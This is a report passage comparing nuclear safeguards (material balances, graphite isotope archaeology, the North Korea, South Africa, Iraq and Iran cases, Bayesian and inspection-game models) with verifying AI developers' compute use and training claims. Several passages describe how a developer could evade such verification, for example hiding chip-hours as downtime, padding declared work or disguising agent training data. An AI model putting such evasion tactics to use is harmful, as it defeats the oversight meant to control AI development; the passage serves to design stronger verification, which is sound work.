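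A leak at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant tested its accounting against a real loss that nobody was trying to hide. In 2001, officials from the operator and Euratom, the European safeguards authority, had described the plant's system for frequent accounting as "fully operational". Even so, a pipe later leaked for about eight months before the accounting staff noticed an anomaly in March 2005. It took another month to confirm the leak, which had released about 190 kg of plutonium, nearly 24 significant quantities, inside the plant. The accounts still revealed the problem before the safety instruments, several of which were faulty.

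### Seals, cameras and more frequent balances

Because measurement alone cannot reliably detect the loss of 8 kg, inspectors try to avoid measuring the same material again. They use containment (walls, containers and seals that prevent undetected access) and surveillance (mainly cameras). If inspectors measure 100 containers in January, seal them and find the seals intact in December, they can rely on the January measurements. Some seals electronically monitor a loop of optical fibre and log every opening. Cameras and automatic radiation monitors cover the periods when no inspector is present.

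A broken seal does not prove that anyone has removed plutonium, so the IAEA ultimately relies on measurement to find out whether any is missing. Measurement works well for a few containers that inspectors can measure precisely, but measuring plutonium spread through pipes and tanks brings back the uncertainty that the seals were meant to avoid.

Inspectors can also ask for more frequent balances. Avenhaus (1984), in *Decision Procedures for Material Balance Sequences*, argues that a series of balances should have a high probability of detecting a diversion and a short expected time until detection. If the plant in the example closed its books every week, each balance would cover about 154 kg. A 1% error would be 1.5 kg, and the detection limit would fall to about 5 kg. But with a false-alarm rate of 5% a week, an honest plant would have a 93% chance of at least one alarm a year. Reducing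 that chance to 5% would raise the weekly limit to about 7.3 kg, still slightly below a significant quantity.

This calculation is optimistic because it ignores errors in measuring the plutonium inside the process. Lyman reports that a full inventory takes about a week, including cleaning out the equipment, so a plant could not do one every week and would have to estimate much of its stock while operating.

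A patient diverter could also take only 150 g a week, or about 8 kg in a year. To detect this, inspectors would have to add up the weekly balances, and the uncertainty of the total would depend on how the errors combined. Independent random errors would partly cancel out, giving a standard deviation of about 11 kg for the year and a detection limit of about 36 kg. If the same faulty calibration affected every balance, the errors would not cancel out, so the standard deviation would be 80 kg again and the detection limit about 263 kg. Burr and Hamada (2020), in *Bayesian Updating of Material Balances Covariance Matrices Using Training Data*, call the matrix that describes how the errors in successive balances vary together the key quantity in determining the chance of detecting a loss. *International safeguards for a MOX facility*, a study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, applied similar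 methods to a series of MUF − D values to look for falsification spread over a long period.

Even the best of these systems has depended on the operator's cooperation. According to Lyman, members of the team that designed Rokkasho's safeguards thought the most important factor in their success was full cooperation between the IAEA, Japan and the operator. Inspectors there also had to share a laboratory with the operator, which could make tampering easier.

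### Applying the method to compute

In a compute account, unexplained chip-hours correspond to MUF, and a logged training segment that fails its re-run corresponds to a discrepancy that would appear in D. A developer could split hidden training between the two, for example by reporting some of the hours as downtime and adding useless calculations to its declared work to cover the rest. A verifier that tested each quantity separately might find both within normal error. It should therefore estimate the padding in the declared work and add those hours to the unexplained remainder before testing the total. Reported downtime, like waste at a nuclear plant, would also need an independent check.

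A similar detection limit applies to chip-hours. Suppose a verifier could account for the use of 876 million chip-hours with a standard deviation of 1%. Hidden training would have to use about 29 million chip-hours to have a 95% chance of being detected at a 5% false-alarm rate. That is enough for nearly 200 projects the size of DeepSeek's R1. Nobody has set a standard for how efficiently a developer should use its chips, so verifiers have no equivalent of the benchmark that stops nuclear operators from benefiting from poor measurement. A cryptographic commitment to a checkpoint would act as a seal against later changes.

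### Where the comparison fails

Plutonium does not disappear, apart from slow radioactive decay at a known rate. If someone takes 8 kg, the plant remains 8 kg short, and a better measurement years later could reveal the loss. A developer, however, can copy model weights and leave the original intact. Chip-hours are also hard to recover, because an hour passes whether or not the developer uses it. PNC could largely settle the dispute at its fuel factory by taking the equipment apart. Dismantling a data centre would not show how many hours its chips had worked in an earlier month, so the verifier has to record chip use as it happens.

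The chips themselves are more like fuel rods, because inspectors can count them as separate items and any missing chip needs an explanation.

The verifier also can't always subtract one result from the other, as a nuclear inspector can with MUF and D, which are both in kilograms. A re-run may show that a segment is false without showing how many chip-hours the developer diverted. Even a good estimate of the padding in one segment might not apply to others if the developer padded only a few.

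Compute also has no equivalent of the significant quantity. The threshold for plutonium has been 8 kg since at least 1990, and it is based on what someone could make from the material. A training run's value is not proportional to the compute it uses, because it also depends on the starting model, the data and the method. In *SWE-smith*, a small fine-tune on agent recordings produced a model capable of repairing software, while a much larger run on poor data might produce nothing useful. A treaty could set a threshold in chip-hours, but its parties would have to lower it as training methods improved, even if the verifier's measurements became no more precise.

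## Nuclear cases in which physical samples were set against records

Inspectors can balance a plant's material accounts only if someone measured the material while the plant was running. When a state opens a formerly secret programme to inspection, they have to reconstruct years of production from the surviving documents and physical traces. Specialists call this nuclear archaeology. It borrows from nuclear forensics, the analysis of nuclear material to determine its origin and history.

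Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, suggested first checking whether a plant's operating records agree with the declaration and with each other. But people who knew the plant well could invent a consistent false history and alter computer files undetected. Fetter therefore also looked for physical evidence of how the plant had operated.

### How graphite records a reactor's output

All of Russia's weapons plutonium came from reactors with graphite cores. These reactors make plutonium when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. Neutrons also pass through the graphite, where they gradually change the mix of isotopes (atoms of the same element with different masses) in impurities such as boron and titanium. The change at any point depends on the fluence, a measure of how many neutrons have passed through that point.

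Nobody knows exactly how much titanium a graphite block originally contained, but inspectors do know the natural ratio between titanium's isotopes. In the simplest case, one isotope of an element absorbs neutrons and another does not, which gives:

ratio now = natural ratio × e^(−σΦ)

Here Φ is the fluence and σ is the cross-section, which measures how readily the isotope absorbs neutrons. Physicists have published measurements of these cross-sections, so inspectors can solve the equation for Φ. A computer model of the reactor then uses the fluence at the sampled points to estimate the plutonium made in the whole core.

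De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt (2021), in *Verifying North Korea's Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology*, derive a general rule for how measurement errors affect the fluence estimate. In the simple case above, a 1% error in the ratio becomes an error of 1% / σΦ in the fluence, which is about 1.4% if the ratio has fallen by half and about 20% if it has fallen by only 5%. Inspectors therefore need elements whose ratios change quickly, such as boron, for a lightly used reactor and slower ones, such as titanium, for a heavily used one.

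*Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2002) describes a test of the method on Trawsfynydd II, a commercial reactor in Wales. Between 1995 and 1997, a team from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States analysed 90 samples from the reactor. It estimated that the reactor had made 3.63 tonnes of plutonium over its lifetime, with a standard error of 5.2%. The operator, Nuclear Electric, had withheld its own production figures to keep the test blind, and the estimate was within 0.3% of them.

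That match was probably partly luck. The estimate missed by only about 11 kg, while the stated standard error of 5.2% is about 189 kg. If the stated error was right, an estimate would come that close only about one time in 20. The team may also have overstated its error, but one test is not enough to tell. For an inspector, 189 kg is the safer guide to the method's likely error, and it equals nearly 24 of the IAEA's significant quantities.

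Nuclear Electric also supplied the reactor's design, operating conditions and fuel history, so the physical estimate relied partly on records. The laboratory's primer, *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method* (2004), explains that inspectors don't need a detailed operating history but can use one to reduce uncertainty. The published error estimates are lower when such a history is used.

| Basis of the estimate | Knowledge of how the reactor operated | Standard error |
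|---|---|---|
| Calculation for a generic reactor, about 30 samples | Very little | 7% |
| Test at Trawsfynydd II, 90 samples | Design, conditions and fuel history | 5.2% |
| Later calculation for a single reactor | Operating conditions known fairly well | 2.55% |
| Performance claimed in 2014 | Well-characterised reactor | Under 2% |

Only the Trawsfynydd figure was checked against known output. *The Future of Nuclear Archaeology* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2014) gives the last figure and also calculates what sampling all 13 Russian production reactors could achieve. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel out, leaving an uncertainty of about 1.45 tonnes in a total of 145 tonnes, compared with 8 tonnes for the best estimate from public information. Even 1.45 tonnes is about 180 significant quantities.

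The graphite also can't show what the neutrons were used for. Fetter notes that a reactor can use them to make either plutonium or tritium, another weapons material, and that the fluence would be virtually the same in either case. This is mainly a problem for reactors that use heavy water instead of graphite.

Inspectors have fewer options for other kinds of plant. Gasner and Glaser (2011), in *Nuclear Archaeology for Heavy-Water-Moderated Plutonium Production Reactors*, calculated that aluminium parts could take the place of graphite, but had not tested this in the field. For highly enriched uranium, the other main weapons material, Wood and colleagues knew of no comparably accurate method in 2014. By then, no one had formally used the graphite method to verify a state's declaration either.

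Taking the samples requires the operator's cooperation. *Trepanning Graphite Samples at a Shutdown Magnox Reactor* (Bowerman, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) describes a joint American and British exercise at Trawsfynydd's other reactor in 2022. The team shipped its equipment in four containers and cut 48 samples in five weeks, recording each position to within 6 mm. The reactor had been closed for about three decades, but inspectors can wait that long because the isotopes the method uses are stable or extremely long-lived.

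### Reconstructing a history from documents or waste

In *Document-Based Nuclear Archaeology* (2022), Reistad, Glaser and colleagues worked from operating records instead. They examined one week in early 2010 at JEEP II, a two-megawatt research reactor in Norway that ran from 1966 to 2018. A digital recorder had stored readings from radiation detectors every 20 seconds, and a pen recorder had drawn the temperature of the cooling water on a paper roll. By comparing the two records, the researchers established when the reactor had been running. Over the week it produced 66.9% of the energy it could have produced at full power.

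Calculations of plutonium production start from this percentage, the capacity factor. For JEEP II, it gives 9.36 megawatt-days of energy (2 megawatts × 7 days × 0.669). A reactor designed to make plutonium would have produced roughly 9 grams from that much energy, by Fetter's rule of thumb of about one gram per megawatt-day.

Agreement between the two sensors guards against a faulty instrument because they measured different physical quantities. Using both also makes forgery harder, since a forger would have to make the temperature and radiation readings match through every shutdown. But the same institute kept both records, and the exercise covered one week of a cooperative operator's 52 years. Nobody tried to deceive the researchers, so the exercise doesn't show how often the method would catch a forgery.

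Reistad and colleagues also published a hash of the digital file. Anyone can check that the file hasn't changed since the team obtained it in July 2021, but the hash can't rule out changes in the preceding 11 years. For paper records, an examiner could analyse the ink or check that a chart came from the right type of machine. Dating the paper is difficult, and a forger might have kept old blank paper.

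Waste from reprocessing plants is another possible source. Jung, Figueroa and Göttsche (2024), in *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste*, used Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of possible histories and gives more weight to those that would produce the measured isotope ratios. Their program estimated the reactor type and four facts about the fuel, including its burnup (the energy produced per kilogram) and how long ago it left the reactor. In 573 of 600 simulated cases, all four true values fell within the program's 95% ranges.

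The test conditions were easy because Jung and colleagues generated the data with the same models that the program used to interpret it, so errors in the models' physics could not affect the results. The program also had trouble when waste from two batches of fuel was mixed, and it mostly failed when both batches had low burnup (1.5 and 3 megawatt-days per kilogram in the tests). Weapons-grade plutonium comes from fuel with low burnup, about 1.3 megawatt-days per kilogram in Gasner and Glaser's model reactor, so the method was weakest on the kind of waste that an inspector might most need to analyze.

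### North Korea: samples contradict a declaration

North Korea told the IAEA in May 1992 that it had separated plutonium from reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the plant's equipment and had laboratories work out the age of the plutonium they found. Some of any such plutonium is plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, so the ratio of the two starts again from zero:

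americium-241 / plutonium-241 ≈ e^(0.048t) − 1, where t is the number of years since separation.

The ratio is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, the samples should have had a single age. Instead they pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium in the plant's waste did not match the declared product either.

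The IAEA concluded that the declaration was incomplete but could not tell from the particles whether grams or kilograms were missing. In February 1993 it asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. The following year, North Korea unloaded the reactor without preserving a record of where each fuel rod had been, so inspectors could no longer use the rods to determine whether this was the reactor's first load of fuel.

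North Korea's reactor had shut down for 70 to 100 days in 1989, and de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt consider the possibility that the country replaced all 50 tonnes of fuel then, with an average burnup of 185 megawatt-days per tonne. At one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, that fuel would have contained about 9 kg, around 100 times the declared amount.

Graphite samples could still test this, because the graphite stayed in place when the fuel was replaced. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt estimate that the reactor had made 77 kg of plutonium by 2020 if no fuel was unloaded early. If the rest of the account were exact, a standard error of 2% would let inspectors detect an extra 5 kg with 95% probability and a 5% false-alarm rate. With an error of 7%, the smallest excess they could detect that reliably would be about 18 kg, and they would have about an even chance of detecting the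 extra 9 kg.

In June 2008, North Korea supported a new plutonium declaration with 18,000 pages of records. Reistad and colleagues write that little is publicly known about what resulted from them, but American officials told reporters that the pages themselves carried traces of highly enriched uranium. North Korea denied enriching uranium at the time, but in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant. The traces alone could not have proved that North Korea was enriching uranium, since they might also have come from contaminated foreign equipment.

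The samples showed that North Korea's 1992 declaration was wrong, and nothing made public since has overturned that finding. Neither the samples nor the records have settled how much plutonium the country separated before 1994.

### South Africa: records that held up

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and declared its stock of highly enriched uranium, but did not mention that it had used the uranium to build nuclear weapons. In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had made six nuclear devices and dismantled them. The pilot plant that supplied the weapons programme had closed in 1990, and the IAEA had to establish whether South Africa had declared all the uranium from the plant.

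Physical traces were of limited use because enriching uranium does not leave evidence as clear as that in graphite. Fetter had proposed measuring uranium-234 in the leftover depleted uranium to find out what the plant had been making, but the natural amount of uranium-234 can vary by more than 10% between ores, which is about as large as the difference the method has to detect.

Inspectors therefore relied mainly on the plant's operating and accounting records, but they also interviewed staff and measured the remaining material. Their first calculations did not balance. After further work on the records and the depleted uranium, the IAEA concluded in 1993 that the amount the plant could have produced was consistent with the declaration, given the normal uncertainties.

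No public evidence has since contradicted that conclusion. More detailed records corrected an early impression that uranium might be missing. They were persuasive partly because South Africa had already given up its weapons and was allowing unusually wide access, so the case doesn't show how well the same checks would work against a state that was still cheating. The original declaration also shows that a correct account of quantities can conceal what the material was for, since the uranium figures were consistent both before and after people outside the programme learned its purpose.

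### Iraq: gaps mistaken for hidden weapons

Iraq's first declarations after the 1991 Gulf War omitted a large uranium enrichment programme. Iraq admitted the programme in July 1991, after inspectors had photographed trucks removing the equipment. Later, United Nations inspectors found that Iraq had imported far more growth medium for bacteria than its hospitals needed, and that it could not account for about 17 tonnes. The gap suggested a hidden programme, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons agents.

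By early 2003, inspectors faced more gaps in Iraq's account of its weapons. Iraq had declared using 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but an Iraqi air force document put the number at 13,000. The other 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Iraq claimed that it had destroyed its remaining weapons in 1991, but it had done much of this without inspectors present and kept few records. The Security Council had made Iraq responsible for proving that the weapons were gone.

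Many governments took the gaps to mean that Iraq was hiding stocks. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, warned the Security Council in February 2003 against concluding that the unaccounted-for agent existed, though he did not rule it out. Iraq proposed testing the soil at a site where it said it had dumped anthrax. Blix replied in March that even if tests could measure how much anthrax was in the ground, inspectors would still have to find out how much Iraq had made.

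After the invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group searched sites and questioned officials. It reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles, only small numbers of old munitions, and that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. The physical search corrected an inference drawn from incomplete and conflicting records.

The same kind of reasoning had been right in 1995 and wrong in 2003, because states that are hiding nothing can also have gaps in their accounts. Wood and colleagues (2014) report unexplained differences of 2.4 tonnes in the American plutonium account and 0.29 tonnes in the British one, which the two governments attribute largely to poor records and early measurements. Suppose such a gap would appear for every state with hidden weapons and for 90% of states that had destroyed their weapons without proper records. Finding a gap would then have a likelihood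 ratio of 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1, and would raise a 20% probability of hidden weapons only to about 22%.

Some of the most influential documents in the case, letters describing a uranium deal between Iraq and Niger, were forgeries. The IAEA reported this in March 2003 after comparing the letters' form and contents with genuine correspondence. A foreign government had given the letters to the inspectors. A verifier therefore has to authenticate the accuser's documents as well as those of the accused.

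An AI developer could put itself in Iraq's position by abandoning an agent project and deleting the weights without inspectors present. If the verifier later found unexplained chip-hours, the developer could not produce the weights to account for them. Inviting inspectors to watch the deletion would help less than it would have in Iraq, because they could not be sure that no other copy existed.

### Iran: particles with more than one explanation

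In 2003 Iran told the IAEA that it had developed its centrifuges (fast-spinning machines for enriching uranium) on its own and had not yet used uranium in them. Inspectors took samples at the Natanz enrichment plant and at Kalaye Electric, a Tehran workshop that Iran had renovated beforehand. At both sites they found particles of enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared. Iran then said that the centrifuges contained contaminated foreign parts, and in October it admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium at the workshop.

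The highly enriched particles could have come from secret enrichment in Iran or from the foreign parts, and more samples from Iran might not have shown which. In 2005 Pakistan, the source of the centrifuge design, gave the IAEA some of its own components for comparison. The Iranian samples had already shown that Iran's first account was false, but the IAEA concluded that the comparison tended to support Iran's second account for most of the highly enriched uranium.

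From 2019, inspectors found man-made uranium particles at several places that Iran had never declared as nuclear sites. Iran suggested that saboteurs might have planted some of the particles. In a 2025 assessment, the IAEA rejected Iran's explanations as not technically credible and linked three of the sites to an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. On 12 June 2025, its board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement.

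The board's stated ground for that decision was Iran's repeated failure since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and activities, according to the text of a later IAEA report that the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). This was a narrower ground than secret weapons work. The particles had shown that Iran had something to explain, and the board found it in breach for not doing so.

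Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and a new Iranian law suspended cooperation. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void in November. A second war began on 28 February 2026. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*).

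As of mid-November 2026, the only site in Iran that inspectors had been able to visit that year was the Bushehr power plant. As a result, they can't verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material, according to the Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA says it can't rule out diversion, which is different from finding that it happened. The agency has also never inspected the enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

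Tabnak's *ادعای گروسی درباره بی اطلاعی از ذخایر اورانیوم ایران* (2026) reports that Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, objects that the IAEA is penalizing Iran for uncertainty that the country's attackers created. The bombing helps explain why inspectors lost track of the uranium, but it does not account for the particles they had found earlier at undeclared sites. The IAEA says Iran has not engaged with it about those particles either. Nobody outside Iran can currently check whether the IAEA's 2025 assessment was right in every respect, or where the uranium is now.

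### Why weights do not record training as graphite records neutrons

The samples from North Korea and Iran could overturn a declaration because known physics connects a nuclear trace to its cause. Plutonium-241 decays at the same rate in every country, and the cross-sections that worked in Wales would also apply in North Korea, so inspectors can test the method on a cooperative state's reactor and have good reason to trust it elsewhere.

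No comparable physical law links a model's weights to its training history. The clues researchers have found, such as the share of weights that reinforcement learning leaves unchanged, depend on the developer's choices. A test that works perfectly on one company's models might fail on another's, even if neither is trying to cheat.

Nuclear inspectors also know the natural ratio of titanium's isotopes, so they don't need the operator to supply a starting point. In Iran, inspectors had the Pakistani components as an independent reference to compare with the particles. Most of the weight tests start from an earlier checkpoint, which may have to come from the developer. A verifier examining a new frontier model may have no independent reference.

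The traces also differ in how easily a cheater could remove them. To restore the original isotope ratios in a reactor core, an operator would have to replace the graphite. This may be possible, since Wood and colleagues (2002) report that many Russian reactors have had the graphite linings of their fuel channels replaced. But it requires heavy work on radioactive equipment, and other parts of the core would still carry the old ratios. In Iran, particles survived the renovation of a whole workshop. A model's weights, however, can be changed just by training it further. Khilar's penalty and the ordinary text that Minder and colleagues mixed in both show that hiding a trace can take little effort.

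A reactor can't make plutonium without exposing its graphite to neutrons, but training a copy of a predictor as an agent leaves no trace in the original file. A graphite test would also miss an undeclared reactor, though a second reactor is far harder to build and hide than a copied file.

Researchers could still give the weight tests a trial like the one at Trawsfynydd. A developer would train a large model, seal the training transcript, and let an outside team estimate from the weights how much of the training was reinforcement learning. The team would publish its estimate and margin of error before anyone opened the transcript. An accurate estimate would be encouraging, but because it wouldn't rest on a fixed law, researchers would need to repeat the trial for new training methods and with developers who tried to hide the answer.

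For future monitoring, de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt discuss an alternative to relying on the impurities already in the graphite. Inspectors could place small "monitor tags" in a reactor before it runs and collect them later. The tags would contain isotopes chosen to record the fluence as precisely as possible, but nobody has yet designed them. The closest counterparts in AI are the weight snapshots that Shavit wanted chips to log during training and the fingerprints that Liu and Sharma's software takes at each update. Such records could preserve details of the training that the final weights do not, but the verifier would have to trust the hardware and software that made them.

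## Bayesian rules for combining weak and dependent evidence

Inspectors in North Korea, South Africa and Iraq had to decide how far to trust samples, documents and official explanations that conflicted. They relied mostly on expert judgement. Probability theory offers a more explicit method that at least shows which assumptions the conclusion depends on.

### Two checks on one developer

Multiplying prior odds by a likelihood ratio, as in the earlier calculations, is the odds form of Bayes' rule. With two pieces of evidence it becomes:

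odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio of result 1 × likelihood ratio of result 2

Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, that the developer in the example trained its supposed predictor as an agent. The verifier runs a weight audit, which looks for signs of agentic training in the finished model, and a record check, which examines the training transcript and re-runs parts of it. The weight audit flags 60% of violators and 20% of compliant developers, while the record check flags 80% of violators and 2% of compliant developers. These rates are illustrative, since researchers have seldom measured both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, even for small models.

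At the audit's rates, as calculated earlier, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and a flag has one of 3. A clean record check has a ratio of 0.20 / 0.98, or about 0.204. If both are clean:

1/9 × 0.5 × 0.204 = 0.0113, a probability of about 1.1%

If the audit flags the model but the records are clean:

1/9 × 3 × 0.204 = 0.068, a probability of about 6.4%

A flag from the record check is much stronger evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.02 = 40, which on its own would raise the probability from 10% to 82%. Most of that strength comes from the low false-alarm rate. If the record check flagged 20% of compliant developers, as the audit does, its flag would raise the probability only to 31%.

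### Checks that share a weakness

Multiplying the likelihood ratios is valid only if the results of the two checks are conditionally independent. That is, passing one check doesn't change the probability of passing the other, either among violators or among compliant developers.

There is good reason to doubt that weight tests and the record check are independent. Many weight tests depend on the same checkpoints as the record check. A developer skilled enough to forge checkpoints that pass a re-run may also know how to remove the traces auditors look for.

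Suppose that out of 10,000 developers, 1,000 violate the rule and 9,000 comply. The record check clears 200 of the violators and 8,820 of the compliant developers. If the checks are independent, the audit then clears 80 of those 200 violators and flags 120. But if violators who can pass the record check also pass the audit as often as compliant developers do, which is 80% of the time, the audit clears 160 of them and flags 40. Among the compliant developers with clean records, it clears 7,056 and flags 1,764. Violators therefore make up 2.2% of those the audit clears (160 of 7,216) and 2.2% of those it flags (40 of 1,804), so the audit adds no information once the records are clean.

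| Weight audit | Record check | Probability of violation if the checks are independent | Probability if violators who pass the record check also pass the audit as often as honest developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Flag | Clean | 6.4% | 2.2% |
| Clean | Flag | 69% | 63% |
| Flag | Flag | 93% | 94% |

Separate trials of the two checks would not reveal this problem. In the dependent case, the audit flags 70% of the violators that the record check catches and 20% of those it misses, so it still flags 60% of violators overall. To detect the dependence, the verifier would have to run both checks on the same models, including some from developers who were trying to evade both. No published trial appears to have done this.

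False flags on compliant developers can also share a cause. The record check wrongly flags 180 of the 9,000 compliant developers, and an independent audit would flag 36 of those 180. But if some of them had accidentally saved a damaged checkpoint, it might cause both checks to flag them. If the audit flagged 108 of the 180, a second flag would leave the probability of a violation at 82%, the same as after the record check alone.

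### How a cheater's choices change the hit rates

A hit rate is an average over different ways of cheating. The record check's 80% could combine a 95% hit rate for developers who fabricate checkpoints with a 20% hit rate for those who disguise an agent's recordings as ordinary text, if four-fifths of past violators fabricated checkpoints (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% = 80%).

Once violators learn this, they will all disguise recordings. The hit rate falls to 20%, and a clean record then has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.98, or about 0.82. A clean record now lowers the 10% suspicion only to 8.3%, where before it lowered it to 2.2%. The verifier might not notice the change, because honest developers would pass as often as before. Flags would fall from 980 to 380 per 10,000 developers, which could easily look like better compliance.

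*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats an inspection as a statistical test in which the inspected party can manipulate the data. This possibility of manipulation separates inspection from ordinary statistical testing.

### Evidence about different claims

Likelihood ratios should be multiplied only when they concern the same claim. The exemption depends on three, concerning the model's origin, the properties of its training and the absence of other large runs. If the verifier is 95% sure of each and they are independent, the probability that all three are true is:

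0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857, or about 86%

Three reassuring findings that each leave a 5% chance of a violation together leave a 14% chance of at least one, if the claims are independent. If they are not, the chance could be anywhere from 5%, if the same developers fail on all three claims, to 15%, if no developer fails on more than one.

Strong evidence for one claim can't make up for weak evidence for another. Suppose the two clean checks leave a 1.1% probability that the developer's account of its declared model is false, but the verifier sees a 10% chance of a hidden training run elsewhere. The probability of compliance is 0.989 × 0.90, or 89%. Even a perfect audit of the declared model would raise that only to 90%, so the verifier should use its next inspection to look for hidden data centres.

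### The probability at which to act

A verifier needs more than the probability of a violation to decide whether to accuse, because one of the two possible errors may be much worse than the other. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, assigns a value to each of four outcomes: a correct accusation, a false accusation, a missed violation and a correct decision not to accuse. The verifier should accuse when accusing has a higher expected value than not accusing.

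Let M be the cost of missing a violation, compared with accusing the violator, and F the cost of a false accusation, compared with leaving an honest developer alone. If p is the probability of a violation, the verifier should accuse when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (F + M)

If a missed violation is 19 times as bad as a false accusation, the verifier would accuse a developer when the probability of a violation exceeds 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. A developer with two clean results has a probability of 1.1% and would not be accused. For a developer with a flagged model and clean records, the probability is 6.4% if the checks are independent, which would lead to an accusation, but only 2.2% if they share the weakness described above. The verifier cannot tell which case applies from the published rates of the two checks.

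Milder responses have lower thresholds. If an unnecessary extra inspection does 1/99 as much harm as a missed violation, and the inspection would find any violation, the threshold is a 1% probability of violation. The verifier should then inspect even a developer with two clean results.

### Why a better check can give more ambiguous evidence

So far the prior probability has been a fixed number, but developers decide whether to cheat partly based on how good the checks are. O'Neill modeled this kind of decision in response to Reagan administration officials who wanted arms-control verification to leave as little ambiguity as possible. O'Neill measures ambiguity by how close the observer's estimated probability of cheating is to 50%.

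In the model, an inspected state decides whether to cheat, and an observer state sees a "guilty" or "innocent" signal and decides whether to accuse it. The observer gains 1 if the inspected state complies and isn't accused, loses 1 if it misses a violation, and gets 0 for any accusation. It therefore accuses when it thinks the probability of cheating is above 50%. The inspected state gets 0 for complying and −1 for cheating and being accused. Its reward for cheating without being accused is between 0 and 1, and only the inspected state knows the exact value.

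O'Neill then looked for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change alone. With the weaker test, a cheater faces about a 32% chance of accusation, and cheating is worthwhile if the reward is above about 0.47. The better test raises the chance of accusation to 47% and the reward threshold to 0.88.

| | Weaker test | Better test |
|---|---|---|
| "Guilty" signal if the state cheated | 30% | 76% |
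| "Guilty" signal if it complied | 20% | 10% |
| Probability of cheating before any signal | 53% | 12% |
| Probability after a "guilty" signal | 63% | 50% |
| Probability after an "innocent" signal | 50% | 3% |

The better test produces stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 7.6 for a "guilty" signal instead of 1.5. But it also deters most cheating, so the observer starts out much less suspicious, and a "guilty" signal raises its estimated probability of cheating only to 50%. That is exactly its threshold for acting, so the observer no longer knows what to do.

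The observer still gains from the better test. O'Neill's table gives the observer's expected benefit as 0.727 with the weaker test and 0.891 with the better one. The values and strategies in the paper work out to about 0 and 0.77 instead, but the benefit is higher with the better test on either set of figures.

The same thing could happen with the record check. Suppose an improved version flags 90% of violators and 1% of compliant developers, and deters so many that only 1% of developers still cheat. A flagged developer would then have a 48% probability of being a violator, compared with 82% under the original check. Critics might call the new check inconclusive even though it had prevented nine-tenths of the violations.

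O'Neill also found a case where a better test led to slightly more cheating. A test with half the false alarms (10% instead of 20%) and almost the same hit rate (46% instead of 44%) made the observer more cautious about accusing. The chance of a false accusation fell from 24% to 10%, while cheating rose from 12.5% to 14.3%. Both sides preferred the new test. A verifier therefore can't judge a check only by how many violations occur under it.

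### Partners who may not respond to deterrence

Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, adds uncertainty about what kind of state the partner is. In the example, the verifier uses seismic instruments to check compliance with a limit on the size of nuclear tests. The partner may always comply, always violate, or want to violate but comply if the checks are good enough. The verifier has to choose how large a seismic reading must be before it makes a challenge.

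If the partner is probably deterrable, the best threshold in Weissenberger's model is the one that produces the fewest false challenges while still making compliance worthwhile. In practice, the verifier should set the threshold slightly lower, because deterrence collapses if it is even a little too high. If the partner is probably not deterrable, the verifier should treat its conduct as fixed and weigh the two errors by their probabilities, as in the calculation of the 5% threshold.

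Under this model, the best policy can be not to check at all. Suppose correctly accepting compliance is worth 1, a false challenge 0.7 and a missed violation 0. If effective deterrence requires falsely challenging 20% of compliant conduct, verification lowers the expected value by 0.20 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.06 when the partner complies. If the partner either always complies or complies only when deterred, deterrence is worthwhile only if the chance that it needs deterring is above 6%. Below that, the best policy is to make almost no challenges. That policy may have seemed reasonable as the Cold War ended, but it requires a confidence in the partner's intentions that AI rivals do not have.

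Weissenberger and O'Neill disagree about whether the verifier can bind itself. In Weissenberger's model, the verifier commits in advance to a threshold for challenging its partner and keeps to it, even though a challenge can only do harm once the partner has decided to comply. O'Neill objects that a government would then sometimes have to accuse a partner it believed innocent, and that the partner may doubt it would. An AI treaty could make the commitment more credible by having certain flags automatically trigger an inspection.

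### Inspection games

Both models are inspection games. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, describe the aim of such games as finding an inspection scheme that ideally induces legal behaviour, assuming that any violator acts strategically. Many of these games concern when to inspect.

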